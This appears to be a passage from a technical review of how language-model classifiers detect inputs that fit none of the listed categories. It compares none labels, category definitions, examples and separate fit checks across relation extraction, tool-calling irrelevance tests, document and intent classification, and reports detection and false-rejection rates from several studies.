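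The mix of pairs could produce much of the fall without any change in the model. Suppose that a model wrongly assigns a relation to half of all NULL pairs. In 1,000 pairs, that makes 87 false relations if 17.4% of the pairs are NULL, and 478 if 95.6% are, when only 44 pairs have a real relation to find. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. Wan and colleagues blame the vague meaning of NULL. Many of the errors involve near out-of-scope inputs, where, they write, the two things are related but in a way that the list doesn't include.

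Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, provide the missing rates for a newer model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They put NO-RELATION in the label list and tested the model on SciERC, a set of abstracts from AI papers. It correctly rejected 45 of the 1,475 unrelated pairs, a detection rate of 3.1%, and wrongly rejected none of the 980 related pairs. The model evidently did not choose the label at random, but it hardly ever chose it. It wrongly assigned one relation, EVALUATE-FOR, 851 times, compared with 248 times when the test contained only related pairs.

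Across eight datasets, the same model assigned a relation to 80.7% of unrelated pairs on average, with rates ranging from 55.6% on the news collection TACRED to 100% on NYT11, another news collection. Increasing model size helped only a little. On SciERC, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rejected 13.2% of unrelated pairs, and 96% of its rejections were correct.

Noisy labels could explain such figures, as they could for BANKING77. When a program labels a dataset by looking up pairs in a database, "no relation" may mean only that the database has no entry for the pair, as Alam and colleagues warn. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen2.5 wrongly assigned a relation to only 10.8% of the unrelated SciERC pairs after ordinary training on the task, so the difference between related and unrelated pairs must be fairly consistent in that dataset. The model may have learned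 from training where the annotators drew the line, which it could not learn from the label alone.

Li, Wang and Ke (2023) were more positive about prompting. In *Revisiting Large Language Models as Zero-shot Relation Extractors*, they concluded that large models handle the "none of the above" relation effectively with their method, SuMASK, which recasts the task as question answering. Yang and colleagues tested SuMASK with GPT-3.5 and found that it wrongly assigned a relation to 20.4% of unrelated pairs on TACRED, 76.2% on a dataset about drug interactions, and 41.2% on average over the eight datasets. That average is about half the error rate of Qwen2.5-14B with a plain prompt, though part of the difference may come from the model. Li and colleagues' conclusion seems fair for some news text but too optimistic in general.

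The form of the none label may also matter. *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors* (2023) turned every relation into a full sentence about the two entities and offered "none" as a sentence of the same kind. With these options, text-davinci-003 improved substantially on TACRED on measures that include "no relation", without a tuned threshold. The comparison changed all the options at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of rewording "none". Still, trying a none label worded like the other options takes little effort.

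Models can also overuse "none". In *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025), models adapted to one dataset and tested on another often answered "None" even when the relation was plain. One answered "None" for "My name is Ruben and I am from Holland", where the correct relation was the place a person has lived. Reluctance to answer "none" is therefore not built into language models, and training on particular data can reverse it.

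### Requests with no suitable tool

In tests of tool use, the model can reject a request by replying in ordinary text instead of calling a function. This option is not a label, and it may not be stated in an instruction either. The most common such test is the irrelevance test in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a set of requests that none of the available functions can serve, which the model passes by explaining this or making no call. A companion relevance test checks that the model does make a call when a function fits. The pass rate on the irrelevance test approximates a detection rate, and the failure rate on the relevance test approximates a false rejection rate.

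Papers often report only the irrelevance score, which some early ones call "relevance". *ChatGLM* (2024) uses that name and lists 45.8% for Llama 3 8B, which scored 43.1%, 3.8% and 2.1% in different parts of KNOW-NO. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) used 240 irrelevance requests, each with a single unsuitable function. Depending on the model, 37 to 215 of these requests still led to a call, so detection rates ranged from about 85% down to 10%. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the paper also includes requests that a function can serve.

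*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) separates choosing a function from deciding whether any function applies. The system it tested picked the right function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions. Lengthening the list from 2 functions to 64 made almost no difference, but the added functions were all on distant topics, and none of the 29 errors involved them. On 100 separate cases that tested whether any function applied at all, the system was right only 52.0% of the time. That sample is small, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The system's wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a rule that blocked calls below 0.7 would have let many of them through. Evidently, a system can choose well from a list and still fail to notice when nothing on it applies.

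Improving one of these skills can even weaken the other. *Hammer* (2024) found that training small models to choose functions made them more accurate at choosing but worse at recognising irrelevant functions. Its remedy was to alter 7,500 training examples in the same way as a removed-label test, deleting the correct function from each and making an empty list the right answer.

### Models released in 2026

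Few tests of a bare "none" label cover models released in 2026. The closest is Larson and Leach's October 2026 test on scanned pages, but their label came with a sentence explaining when to use it. Miyai and colleagues' benchmark is still in use. *Dr. No* (2026), a November paper on getting vision-language models to abstain, reports results on all three parts of the benchmark. It also uses UNK-VQA, a test with an explicit "Unanswerable" option. For that test, researchers made questions unanswerable by changing a noun or an attribute, or by pairing them with the wrong scene.

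For plain text classification, the direct comparison between a none label and a none instruction still comes from the five models in KNOW-NO, all from 2024 or earlier. Newer models follow instructions better, which might favour the instruction, but testing that would require the same none option on in-scope and out-of-scope inputs. The test would be cheap, since Xu and colleagues report that running one set of four prompts over the 1,000 BANKING77 messages cost about $15 with GPT-4o.

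## Defining the categories in the prompt

A category's name gives only a rough idea of what belongs in it. In RVL-CDIP, the collection of 400,000 scanned pages that Larson and Leach audited, check stubs belong under "budget" and business cards under "resume". A prompt that lists only the category names omits this information. A *category definition*, text in the prompt that explains what a category contains, could help the model decide whether a page fits. But a broad definition also gives the model more ways to fit a page into a category, so definitions could raise or lower the detection rate.

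### Three prompts for sixteen types of document

Larson and Leach made the most direct comparison of short and long prompts for rejection. Their Prompt 1 lists only the sixteen category names. Prompt 2 adds a short definition of each category as RVL-CDIP uses it. They worked out this usage themselves because the dataset's creators never published definitions. They read 1,000 training pages from each category, then revised their criteria while reviewing all 400,000 labels. When one kind of page appeared in two categories, they compared how common it was in each. For example, scanned checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages they read but only 3.8% of the invoices, so they assigned checks to "budget".

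Prompt 3 uses dictionary-style definitions written without reference to the dataset. The table shows three of the sixteen categories, with the definitions shortened.

| Category | Prompt 2, dataset-specific | Prompt 3, dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| budget | expense, sales and accounting reports; campaign contribution requests; checks and check stubs | an estimate of income and expense for a future period |
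| presentation | slides; transcripts of speeches and statements; press releases | a document for a formal talk, often with slides |
| resume | resumes, biographical sketches, executive biographies, business cards | a short account of a person's qualifications and experience |

For the rejection test, each prompt also listed the none label "none_of_the_above" as a seventeenth entry. The test documents came from general web searches and from DocumentCloud, a public repository of government and legal documents. None belonged to any of the sixteen categories. They included court filings, instructional guides, sheet music, timelines and schedules. The models received text that a program extracted from each document's first page. Six of the 2,915 documents yielded no text, which left 2,909.

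In April 2026, Larson and Leach gave all three prompts to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered each prompt once per document, at a setting that minimises randomness. The table gives each model's detection rate in percent.

| Model | Prompt 1, names only | Prompt 2, dataset-specific | Prompt 3, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
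| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 8.3 | 20.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.2 | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.2 | 50.7 | 64.2 |

No prompt made any of these models reliable. Even the best combination, Qwen with the dictionary definitions, rejected less than two thirds of the documents. The rejection rate depended more on the model than on the prompt. When the prompt gave only the category names, Qwen's rate was 59 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, while changing the prompt shifted any one model's rate by at most 22 points.

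The dictionary definitions produced the highest detection rate for all four models. The dataset-specific definitions raised the rate for Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b but lowered it for Mistral and Qwen. The two sets of definitions are similar in length, so a longer prompt does not by itself increase rejections.

### Paired tests

Because each model saw the same documents under every prompt, Larson and Leach could compare the prompts document by document. They used McNemar's test, which ignores every document that a model treated the same way under both prompts and looks only at those where the outcome changed. Qwen, for example, rejected 240 documents with names only that it accepted with the dictionary definitions, and 296 the other way round. If neither prompt made rejection more likely, each of these 536 changes would be like a coin toss. With b as the smaller count and c as the larger,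 the probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from 0 to b

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from b + c. For Qwen it comes to 1.7%. Most of the other splits were far more lopsided. The same change of prompt made gpt-oss-20b reject 721 documents that it had accepted, and accept only 86 that it had rejected.

The three prompts and four models give twelve such comparisons, all of which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Cochran's Q test, which compares all three prompts at once, also showed a difference for every model.

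The tests show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance in which documents were sampled. They don't show that definitions caused the differences, because each kind of prompt had only one wording, and models' predictions can also change when a prompt is altered in ways that add no information. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classify political events in news reports. Reversing the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the predictions, although accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%.

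Switching from category names to dictionary definitions changed Qwen's outcome for 18% of the documents, but the net gain was only 56 rejections. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning might have had a similar effect. That is much less likely for gpt-oss-20b, where nine in ten of the changes were towards rejection.

### Labels the models made up

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b rejected documents only by choosing the none label. Mistral more often invented a label, usually "legal_document" or "educational_material". These invented labels accounted for 53% to 64% of its rejections, depending on the prompt. It chose the none label for only 4.8%, 3.9% and 8.4% of the documents under Prompts 1, 2 and 3. Counting only the none label as a rejection would therefore make Mistral look roughly as poor at rejecting documents as Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen also invented labels, but these accounted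 for only 4% to 8% of its rejections.

Models sometimes invent labels for inputs that fit a listed category, so an invented label doesn't always show that the model detected that nothing on the list fitted. Larson and Leach's interpretation of invented labels as a sign of such detection is convincing for a court filing labelled "legal_document", and that label also suggests which category to add.

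Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, asked Mistral 7B to sort sentences from party manifestos with a codebook of 142 categories. In a sample of 62 replies, 45% broke the instruction to return a single listed label. Some named several labels, and others named one that did not exist. The official coders had placed a promise to give new spouses immediate permanent residency under "MINORITY_GROUPS", but the model labelled it "IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW_SPOUSES_POSITIVE". In a test of rejection, this reply would count as a false rejection. The same model gave no such replies in a sample from a codebook with 12 categories, so the length of the list may matter.

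The RVL-CDIP results allow a rough check on whether an invented label is good evidence that a document fits no category. Without a none label, Mistral named no listed category for 7.2% of 38,377 in-scope pages under at least one of the three prompts, so the rate for any single prompt was at most 7.2%. On the out-of-scope documents, invented labels and unreadable replies together made up 12.0%, 8.8% and 19.2% of its answers under the three prompts. Mistral failed to name a listed category more often when none fitted, but the difference was too small to make an invented label good evidence on its own.

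### What the comparison leaves open

Larson and Leach did not measure false rejections, and they warn that their rates show only how readily each model rejects. With the dictionary definitions, gpt-oss-20b's detection rate rose 22 points, but if its false rejection rate rose as much, the model was only rejecting more of everything. Signal-detection measures could show whether that happened, but calculating them requires both rates. Larson and Leach could easily have measured false rejections, because they already had 1,001 readable in-scope pages from the same two sources as the out-of-scope documents.

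The dictionary definitions may lead to more false rejections. A check stub is not an estimate of future income, and a business card is not an account of someone's experience. A model that applied the definitions in Prompt 3 literally would reject both, although RVL-CDIP has a category for each. Whether rejecting them is a mistake depends on the user. An archivist who follows RVL-CDIP's conventions would want the check stub under "budget", while an accountant looking for forecasts might prefer "none".

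Like the other categories, the none label was a bare name in Prompt 1 and had a definition in Prompts 2 and 3. Its definition was one line saying that the document is none of the sixteen types. Larson and Leach did this so that the none label would never be the only entry with a definition or the only one without. But this means that both the sixteen types and the none label gain definitions between Prompt 1 and either longer prompt, so comparing the prompts can't separate the two effects. Defining the none label might by itself have made gpt-oss-20b reject more documents. A prompt with sixteen bare names and a defined none label would show whether it did.

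Prompts 2 and 3 are easier to compare because both define the none label, in only slightly different words. With the dictionary definitions in Prompt 3, Llama 4 Maverick rejected 1.5 points more than with Prompt 2, gpt-oss-20b 6.7, Mistral 11.9 and Qwen 13.4. This fits the idea that models assign more documents to broadly defined categories. Prompt 2 includes "transcripts of speeches and statements" under "presentation", which could seem to cover a witness statement in a court filing, while "a formal talk" would not. But without the false rejection rates, the result fits equally well with the models rejecting more documents in general, including those that belong to a category.

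Every prompt included the same warning against choosing "none" out of uncertainty, so the warning alone can't explain the differences between prompts. But it may have lowered the rejection rate in all of them, so a "none" label without the warning might produce more rejections, both correct and false.

None of the definitions specified what a category excludes, so the comparison tests only one style of definition. Prompt 2, for example, describes letters as often having a letterhead and a "Dear..." salutation, but it doesn't specify which documents with a letterhead are not letters. Such exclusions might help most with rejection, because many out-of-scope inputs resemble something that a definition includes. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of 2026, since all four models tested are open-weight and came out before that year.

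### The same definitions on pages that fit

Larson and Leach also tested the three prompts, without the none label, on the 38,377 RVL-CDIP test pages with readable text and on the 1,001 in-scope pages from DocumentCloud and the web. The pages in the second set belong to the same categories as RVL-CDIP's, but they are unrelated to the tobacco lawsuits that RVL-CDIP's pages come from, and most are newer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

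| Pages | Model | Prompt 1, names only | Prompt 2, dataset-specific | Prompt 3, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 73.8 | 67.8 |
| RVL-CDIP | Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| RVL-CDIP | gpt-oss-20b | 64.6 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| RVL-CDIP | Qwen 3 32B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| Other sources | Llama 4 Maverick | 87.8 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| Other sources | Mistral 7B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |
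| Other sources | gpt-oss-20b | 84.3 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| Other sources | Qwen 3 32B | 85.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 |

On RVL-CDIP, the dataset-specific definitions removed 19% of Llama 4 Maverick's errors and 17% of gpt-oss-20b's. They helped Qwen a little and made Mistral worse. On the pages from other sources, they didn't clearly help any model, and Qwen's score fell 3.8 points. The dictionary definitions had no measurable effect on Llama 4 Maverick or gpt-oss-20b on RVL-CDIP and lowered accuracy for Qwen and Mistral. Larson and Leach conclude that the dataset-specific definitions helped by conveying the dataset's conventions, not by adding detail. A capable model can presumably recognize an invoice without a dictionary definition, but it can't infer that "budget" includes campaign contribution requests.

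Llama 4 Maverick was the most accurate of the four models on both sets of pages but rejected the fewest out-of-scope documents under every prompt, so anyone picking a model by its accuracy on in-scope inputs would have picked the worst one at rejection.

The two kinds of definition also ranked in the opposite order for detection. The dictionary definitions, which did not improve accuracy, raised detection the most. If they gave gpt-oss-20b no useful information about the categories, its extra rejections probably reflect a greater tendency to reject. This is an inference, because a definition could help a model detect that no category applies without helping it choose the right one.

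Studies of political texts also found that definitions help in some tasks and not in others. In a study by He and colleagues, four models sorted political events into fifteen categories. Their average macro-F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for all categories with equal weight, was 0.457 with names only, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with a longer codebook. The codebook added examples and rules for telling similar categories apart, such as one that puts peacekeepers sent to help under "AID" and not "MOBILIZE". When the same predictions were scored only on separating cooperation from conflict, the score rose just from 0.893 to 0.914. The definitions therefore helped most where categories were similar. Every event in the test belonged to one of the fifteen categories, so the study did not directly test rejection.

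*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared category names alone with full codebooks on the three datasets that Halterman and Keith prepared. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, the codebook raised the F1 score of Mistral 7B from 0.449 to 0.548 and that of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B from 0.591 to 0.704. The codebook made no reliable difference for news about US protests, and for party manifestos only the larger model improved, by a small amount. The Pakistan codebook has conventions that nobody could guess from the names, such as coding the discovery of a body with bullet wounds as an assassination. But it is also the only one of the three codebooks that includes examples, which may account for some of the gain.

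### When a definition contradicts its label

A correct answer doesn't show that a model used the definition, because the label alone usually suggests the same answer. To test which one a model uses, Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to a different label. If the definition of a riot appears under "TERRORISM", a model that follows the codebook should classify a report of a riot as "TERRORISM", while a model that relies on the labels' usual meanings should answer "RIOT".

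They tested Mistral 7B on 1,000 texts from each dataset, with ten rearrangements of the definitions. The table shows the percentage of its answers that matched the reassigned definition, the original label or neither. The last column shows the percentage that would match the reassigned definition if the model guessed randomly among the labels.

| Dataset | Reassigned definition | Original label | Another listed label | No valid label | Random guessing |
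|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

Mistral matched the reassigned definition in only 3% to 13% of cases, close to the rate expected from guessing. The reassigned definitions evidently still disrupted its answers. On the Pakistan reports, two thirds of its answers matched neither the reassigned definition nor the original label, and only 21% matched the original label. It had found the original label much more often when given only the category names.

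A larger model followed the definitions more often, but not consistently. In a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement, Llama 3.3 70B matched the reassigned definition for 24.5% of the protest reports and 24.5% of the Pakistan reports, but for none of the manifesto sentences. On the first two datasets, it still chose the original label about twice as often. Mishra and colleagues trained models further on correctly labelled texts, in six combinations of model and dataset. The models then chose the original labels more often in all six, and followed the reassigned definitions more often in only one, by two percentage points. Training can therefore improve a model's accuracy on a codebook while making it less likely to follow revisions to that codebook.

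Models can use definitions when the category names don't conflict with them. He and colleagues replaced all their category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". With short definitions, their four small models still reached an average F1 score of 0.566. When they instead swapped the familiar names among the definitions, the score was only 0.105. They caution that some of the original names remained in the instructions and definitions in both tests, so the swapped prompts contained contradictions beyond the intended one. Still, the neutral-name result is strong evidence that small models can follow a codebook to some extent.

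In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Llama 3, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B on four tasks, using a correlation score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When they swapped the definitions, GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.42 to 0.27 at identifying hate speech. From such falls they draw the more favourable conclusion that models generally put the supplied definitions ahead of what they learned in training. But if the score counts the original labels as correct, a model that fully obeyed the swapped definitions would have scored around zero or below, so GPT-4's 0.74 would suggest that it mostly kept to the usual meanings.

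Unlike the other three models, GPT-4 declined to answer when the prompt gave plainly wrong definitions for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, such as defining "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true. It abstained because the definitions were faulty, not because an input fitted no category. A sorter that records any refusal as "none" could not distinguish between these two reasons.

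All these tests measure whether a model will accept a new meaning for a familiar word. Mishra and colleagues say that their audit tests this kind of remapping and not new category boundaries. Most definitions in ordinary prompts make a much smaller change. They keep a category's usual meaning and move its boundary, for example by extending "budget" to include check stubs, and the boundary is what matters for rejection. A model might refuse to call a riot "TERRORISM" and still apply a rule about check stubs correctly.

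### Exclusions and a defined "other" category

Halterman and Keith come closer to testing category boundaries. They rewrote their codebooks in a fixed format where each category can have a "negative clarification" describing what doesn't belong. For example, the "RIOT" entry excludes a clash between students and police, which belongs under "VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION".

To test whether models apply such exclusions, they added an artificial one to the codebook, saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence about supporting elephants to the documents, and tested the models with and without the rule and with and without the sentence. To pass, a model had to answer correctly in all four cases, dropping the category only when both the rule and the sentence were present. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both did poorly. The models also missed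 realistic exclusions, which they might be less likely to dismiss than an absurd rule about elephants. For example, the manifesto codebook says that the category for expanding welfare "excludes education", but Mistral answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)" for a promise of more financial support for students.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which mattered. Mistral had an F1 score of 0.53 with the complete codebook, and removing parts generally lowered it. But when only the category names and their one-sentence definitions remained, removing the definitions raised the score. They suggest that the model may not have been fully following the definitions, and they warn against generalizing from one model and one codebook.

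That codebook's fallback category, "OTHER", works as a none label with a definition. It covers incidents that are hard to categorise, such as injuries from unexploded shells, and events that don't fit the other categories. Of 4,495 reports, 291 belonged in "OTHER". Mistral assigned 28% of those to "OTHER", but only 20% of all the reports it put there were correctly assigned. That makes about 80 correct rejections and about 325 false ones, which gives both rates that a test of rejection needs, a detection rate of 28% and a false rejection rate of about 8%.

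The model rejected out-of-scope reports more than three times as often as in-scope ones. But four out of five reports in "OTHER" belonged in another category, so a researcher who used it to look for overlooked kinds of violence would mostly find ordinary riots, bombings and killings. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. The definition of "OTHER" also covers cases where the source of the violence is unclear, so it combines uncertain cases with those that fit no category. Its explanatory note lists only five of the eleven other categories, and the prompt ends by asking for the label that "fits best". The model was given the complete codebook, so these rates don't show whether a list of category names alone would have done better or worse.

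## Giving examples, and asking separately whether an input fits

A prompt can describe a category's boundary with a definition, and can also show it with sample messages, either from inside each category or from outside all of them. Another approach is to use separate questions for whether an input fits any category and which one it fits.

### Examples of each category

Sali and Toraman also ran their GPT-4o test, which hides half of the categories, with examples in the prompt and on three datasets of their own. These datasets came from real banking, insurance and telecommunications applications. They gave the model each category, and the "fallback" label, as a tool and forced it to call one, so it could not invent a label. In the names-only version, the tool descriptions were empty. In the other versions, each description held up to 10 or up to 45 sample messages. The table gives percentages,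 averaged over three runs. In-scope F1 is the average F1 score over the listed categories.

| Dataset | Detection, names only | Detection, 10 examples | Detection, 45 examples | In-scope F1, names only | In-scope F1, 10 examples | In-scope F1, 45 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 66.0 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 77.2 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| CLINC150 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| DSTC Finance | 92.3 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
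| Own, banking | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 72.9 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Own, insurance | 80.7 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 77.7 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| Own, telecoms | 81.2 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 78.0 | 76.7 |

Ten examples per category raised in-scope F1 by 6 to 17 points on five of the six datasets. They helped much less with detecting inputs that fit no category. Detection rose by 4 points on CLINC150, barely changed on two datasets, and fell by 10 or 11 points on BANKING77 and the insurance data. Going from 10 examples to 45 changed little.

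The fall on BANKING77 looks less bad once false rejections come in. Sali and Toraman don't report them, but their other figures allow an estimate. If R is the detection rate and F is the F1 score for rejections, then rejection precision is

P = F · R / (2R − F)

and, because about half of the test messages are out-of-scope, the false rejection rate is roughly R · (1 − P) / P. On BANKING77, F was 71.6% with names only and 68.9% with ten examples, which gives false rejection rates of about 18% and 4%. On CLINC150, the same calculation gives 13% and 5%. Examples therefore improved both rates on CLINC150, while on BANKING77 they made GPT-4o reject less of everything. A bank that had been turning away nearly one in five of the requests it supports might gladly accept that exchange.

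The prompt with category examples also had different instructions, so these differences are not due to the examples alone. That prompt included nine worked cases with a made-up list of tools, and in five of them the right answer was "fallback". In one of those five, the input is "I want to cancel my account" and the nearest tool is for cancelling a credit card. The fall on BANKING77 therefore happened even though the prompt showed what lies outside a category as well as what lies inside.

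The effect also depends on the model. Given only the category names, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B detected about 55% of the out-of-scope messages on CLINC150. The prompt with ten examples raised Gemini's rate to 86.4% but Llama's to only 56.8%. Examples don't help every model in ordinary classification either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout did best without examples, while the gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were too small to be statistically reliable.

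Examples can also work poorly when the inputs come from a different source. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, gave models written descriptions and the sample queries most similar to each input, all taken from a deployed shopping assistant. Claude 3 Haiku rejected 59% of the 91 out-of-scope queries to that assistant. With the same pool of samples, it rejected only 2 of 56 out-of-scope questions from a question-and-answer forum that covered more kinds of product. None of the seven models they tested rejected more than 27% of the forum's out-of-scope questions. The forum sample is small, but the drop is large enough to concern anyone who writes examples for one channel and uses them in another.

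### Checking one proposed label

In Sali and Toraman's other method, a small classifier trained on the sample messages proposes one category. GPT-4o then receives that category's name, up to 45 examples of it and the new message, and answers "yes" or "no" on whether the message fits. A "no" counts as a rejection. GPT-4o never has to choose from the list of categories, and the prompt stays short however long the list is.

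They wrote three versions of the question. The *balanced* prompt tells the model to consider the overall theme more than specific words, and its example of a "no" is a question about the weather checked against "Order Food". The *sceptical* prompt, which they call "OOD-Focused", tells the model to pay close attention to subtle differences. Its example of a "no" is a closer match, a request to book a cab checked against "BookFlight". The *contrastive* prompt adds messages from the classifier's second and third choices to show what does not belong. Those messages are in-scope for the sorter as a whole and fall outside only the proposed category, so the user doesn't have to supply out-of-scope examples.

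| Dataset | Detection, balanced | Detection, sceptical | Detection, contrastive | In-scope F1, balanced | In-scope F1, sceptical | In-scope F1, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 62.7 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CLINC150 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| DSTC Finance | 95.9 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Own, banking | 84.6 | 94.0 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
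| Own, insurance | 79.8 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| Own, telecoms | 83.4 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

The sceptical prompt raised detection and lowered in-scope F1 on all six datasets. On BANKING77, it raised detection by 21 points and lowered F1 by about 3. Sali and Toraman conclude that simple prompt engineering can shift the balance between the two without a significant loss in either. That is fair for BANKING77 but not for CLINC150, where detection was already close to its ceiling, so the prompt raised it by under 3 points and lowered F1 by more than 5. By the estimate used above, the false rejection rate on CLINC150 rose from 4% to 13%.

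The contrastive prompt raised detection by 5 to 10 points over the balanced prompt on BANKING77 and the three in-house datasets, and in-scope F1 never changed by more than a point. On CLINC150 and DSTC Finance, where the balanced prompt already detected about 96%, the contrastive prompt did slightly worse. Messages from neighbouring categories seem to help the model tell which inputs fit when detection has room to improve, whereas the sceptical wording mostly makes it reject more.

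Checking a proposed label did better than putting everything in one prompt on both measures for BANKING77 and CLINC150. But the comparison is not quite even, because the small classifier trained on all the available messages, about 100 per category for CLINC150 and 130 for BANKING77. On the insurance data, which has only about five messages per category, a single prompt with ten examples had a higher in-scope F1 (91.1%) than any version of the check. One cause is that the language model can only accept or reject the category the classifier proposes. If that category is wrong for an in-scope message, the model must either falsely reject the message or accept the wrong label.

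The check helped the weaker models most. The next table gives detection rates for the three datasets on which Sali and Toraman compared models. GPT-4o's names-only rates differ from those above by about a point, apparently because the two sets of rates come from separate runs.

| Dataset | Model | Names only | 10 examples | Balanced check | Contrastive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | GPT-4o | 81.3 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
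| CLINC150 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.8 | 86.4 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| CLINC150 | Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5 | 56.8 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| DSTC Finance | GPT-4o | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.9 | 94.1 |
| DSTC Finance | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.2 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| DSTC Finance | Llama 3.1 70B | 73.1 | 85.2 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| Own, insurance | GPT-4o | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 |
| Own, insurance | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.9 | 63.9 | 78.9 | 85.4 |
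| Own, insurance | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.6 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 82.3 |

On CLINC150, the gap between GPT-4o and the other two models shrank from 26 points to less than 2. All three then had an in-scope F1 of about 95%, so the weaker models did not catch up merely by rejecting more messages. Llama 3.1 70B could evidently judge whether a message belonged to one category, even though it often failed to answer "fallback" when choosing among 75 categories.

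### Asking whether the input is an outlier

Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026), in *Prompting for the Unknown*, also separated the two questions, but asked about the whole set of categories at once. In their *implicit* prompt, they show the model labelled examples, ask which class a message belongs to, and add "If unsure, answer unknown". In their *explicit* prompt, they ask only whether the message is "an outlier that differs in its intent", so they need a second prompt to sort the messages that pass. Each kind of prompt has one version with examples from outside the categories and one without, making four designs.

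They tested these designs on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, with messages from BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, a collection of requests to a home assistant. They hid a fifth of the categories and repeated each test five times, so each design has 60 results. The examples from categories on the list were the five messages most similar to the input. Some prompts had examples from outside the list, which were five random messages from categories that weren't in the test either.

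The implicit prompts had better rejection precision, but the explicit prompt without outside examples had the best detection rate and the best F1 score for rejections. Grote and colleagues suggest that a question about outliers directs the model towards what is unusual in a message, so it rejects more messages, whether or not they fit a category. They suggest that the implicit prompt instead presents "unknown" as one class among many.

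It is hard to say how much better the explicit prompt is, because they compare the designs by rank-biserial correlation and don't give the average rates. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and describes how consistently one design beats another across paired tests. The explicit prompt's advantage in detection scored between 0.96 and 1, so it did better in nearly every test, but the margin could be 2 points or 30.

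Adding outside examples to the explicit question raised precision but lowered detection in almost every pair of tests, leaving its detection rate no better than that of the implicit prompts. (One sentence in the paper says that outside examples improved detection, but it contradicts both the effect sizes and the main finding.) The same examples made only a small difference in the implicit prompt. Grote and colleagues had suggested a possible reason for the lower detection before the tests, which is that the model may treat "unknown" as another class, defined by the examples it is given. Five messages about unrelated matters would then teach it to reject messages like those five. Larson and colleagues' trained classifiers had the same difficulty when they learned "out-of-scope" from a limited sample.

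The explicit prompt also differs from the implicit one in labeling the examples "inlier" instead of giving their categories, so the model has no category names to go by. It has to judge whether a message resembles five others, and an in-scope message with unusual wording may well look like an outlier. The prompt might produce fewer false rejections if it included the category names.

None of this made the open models good at rejection. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote of the four models, using the implicit prompt without outside examples, and compared it with a majority vote of three conventional classifiers trained on a few examples per category. The language models' vote was right on 93% of in-scope messages but only 42% of out-of-scope ones. The classifiers' vote was right on 38% of the out-of-scope messages, often different ones, so at least one of the two votes was right on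 61%. A system that rejected a message whenever either vote did would catch that 61%, but it would also make the false rejections of both.

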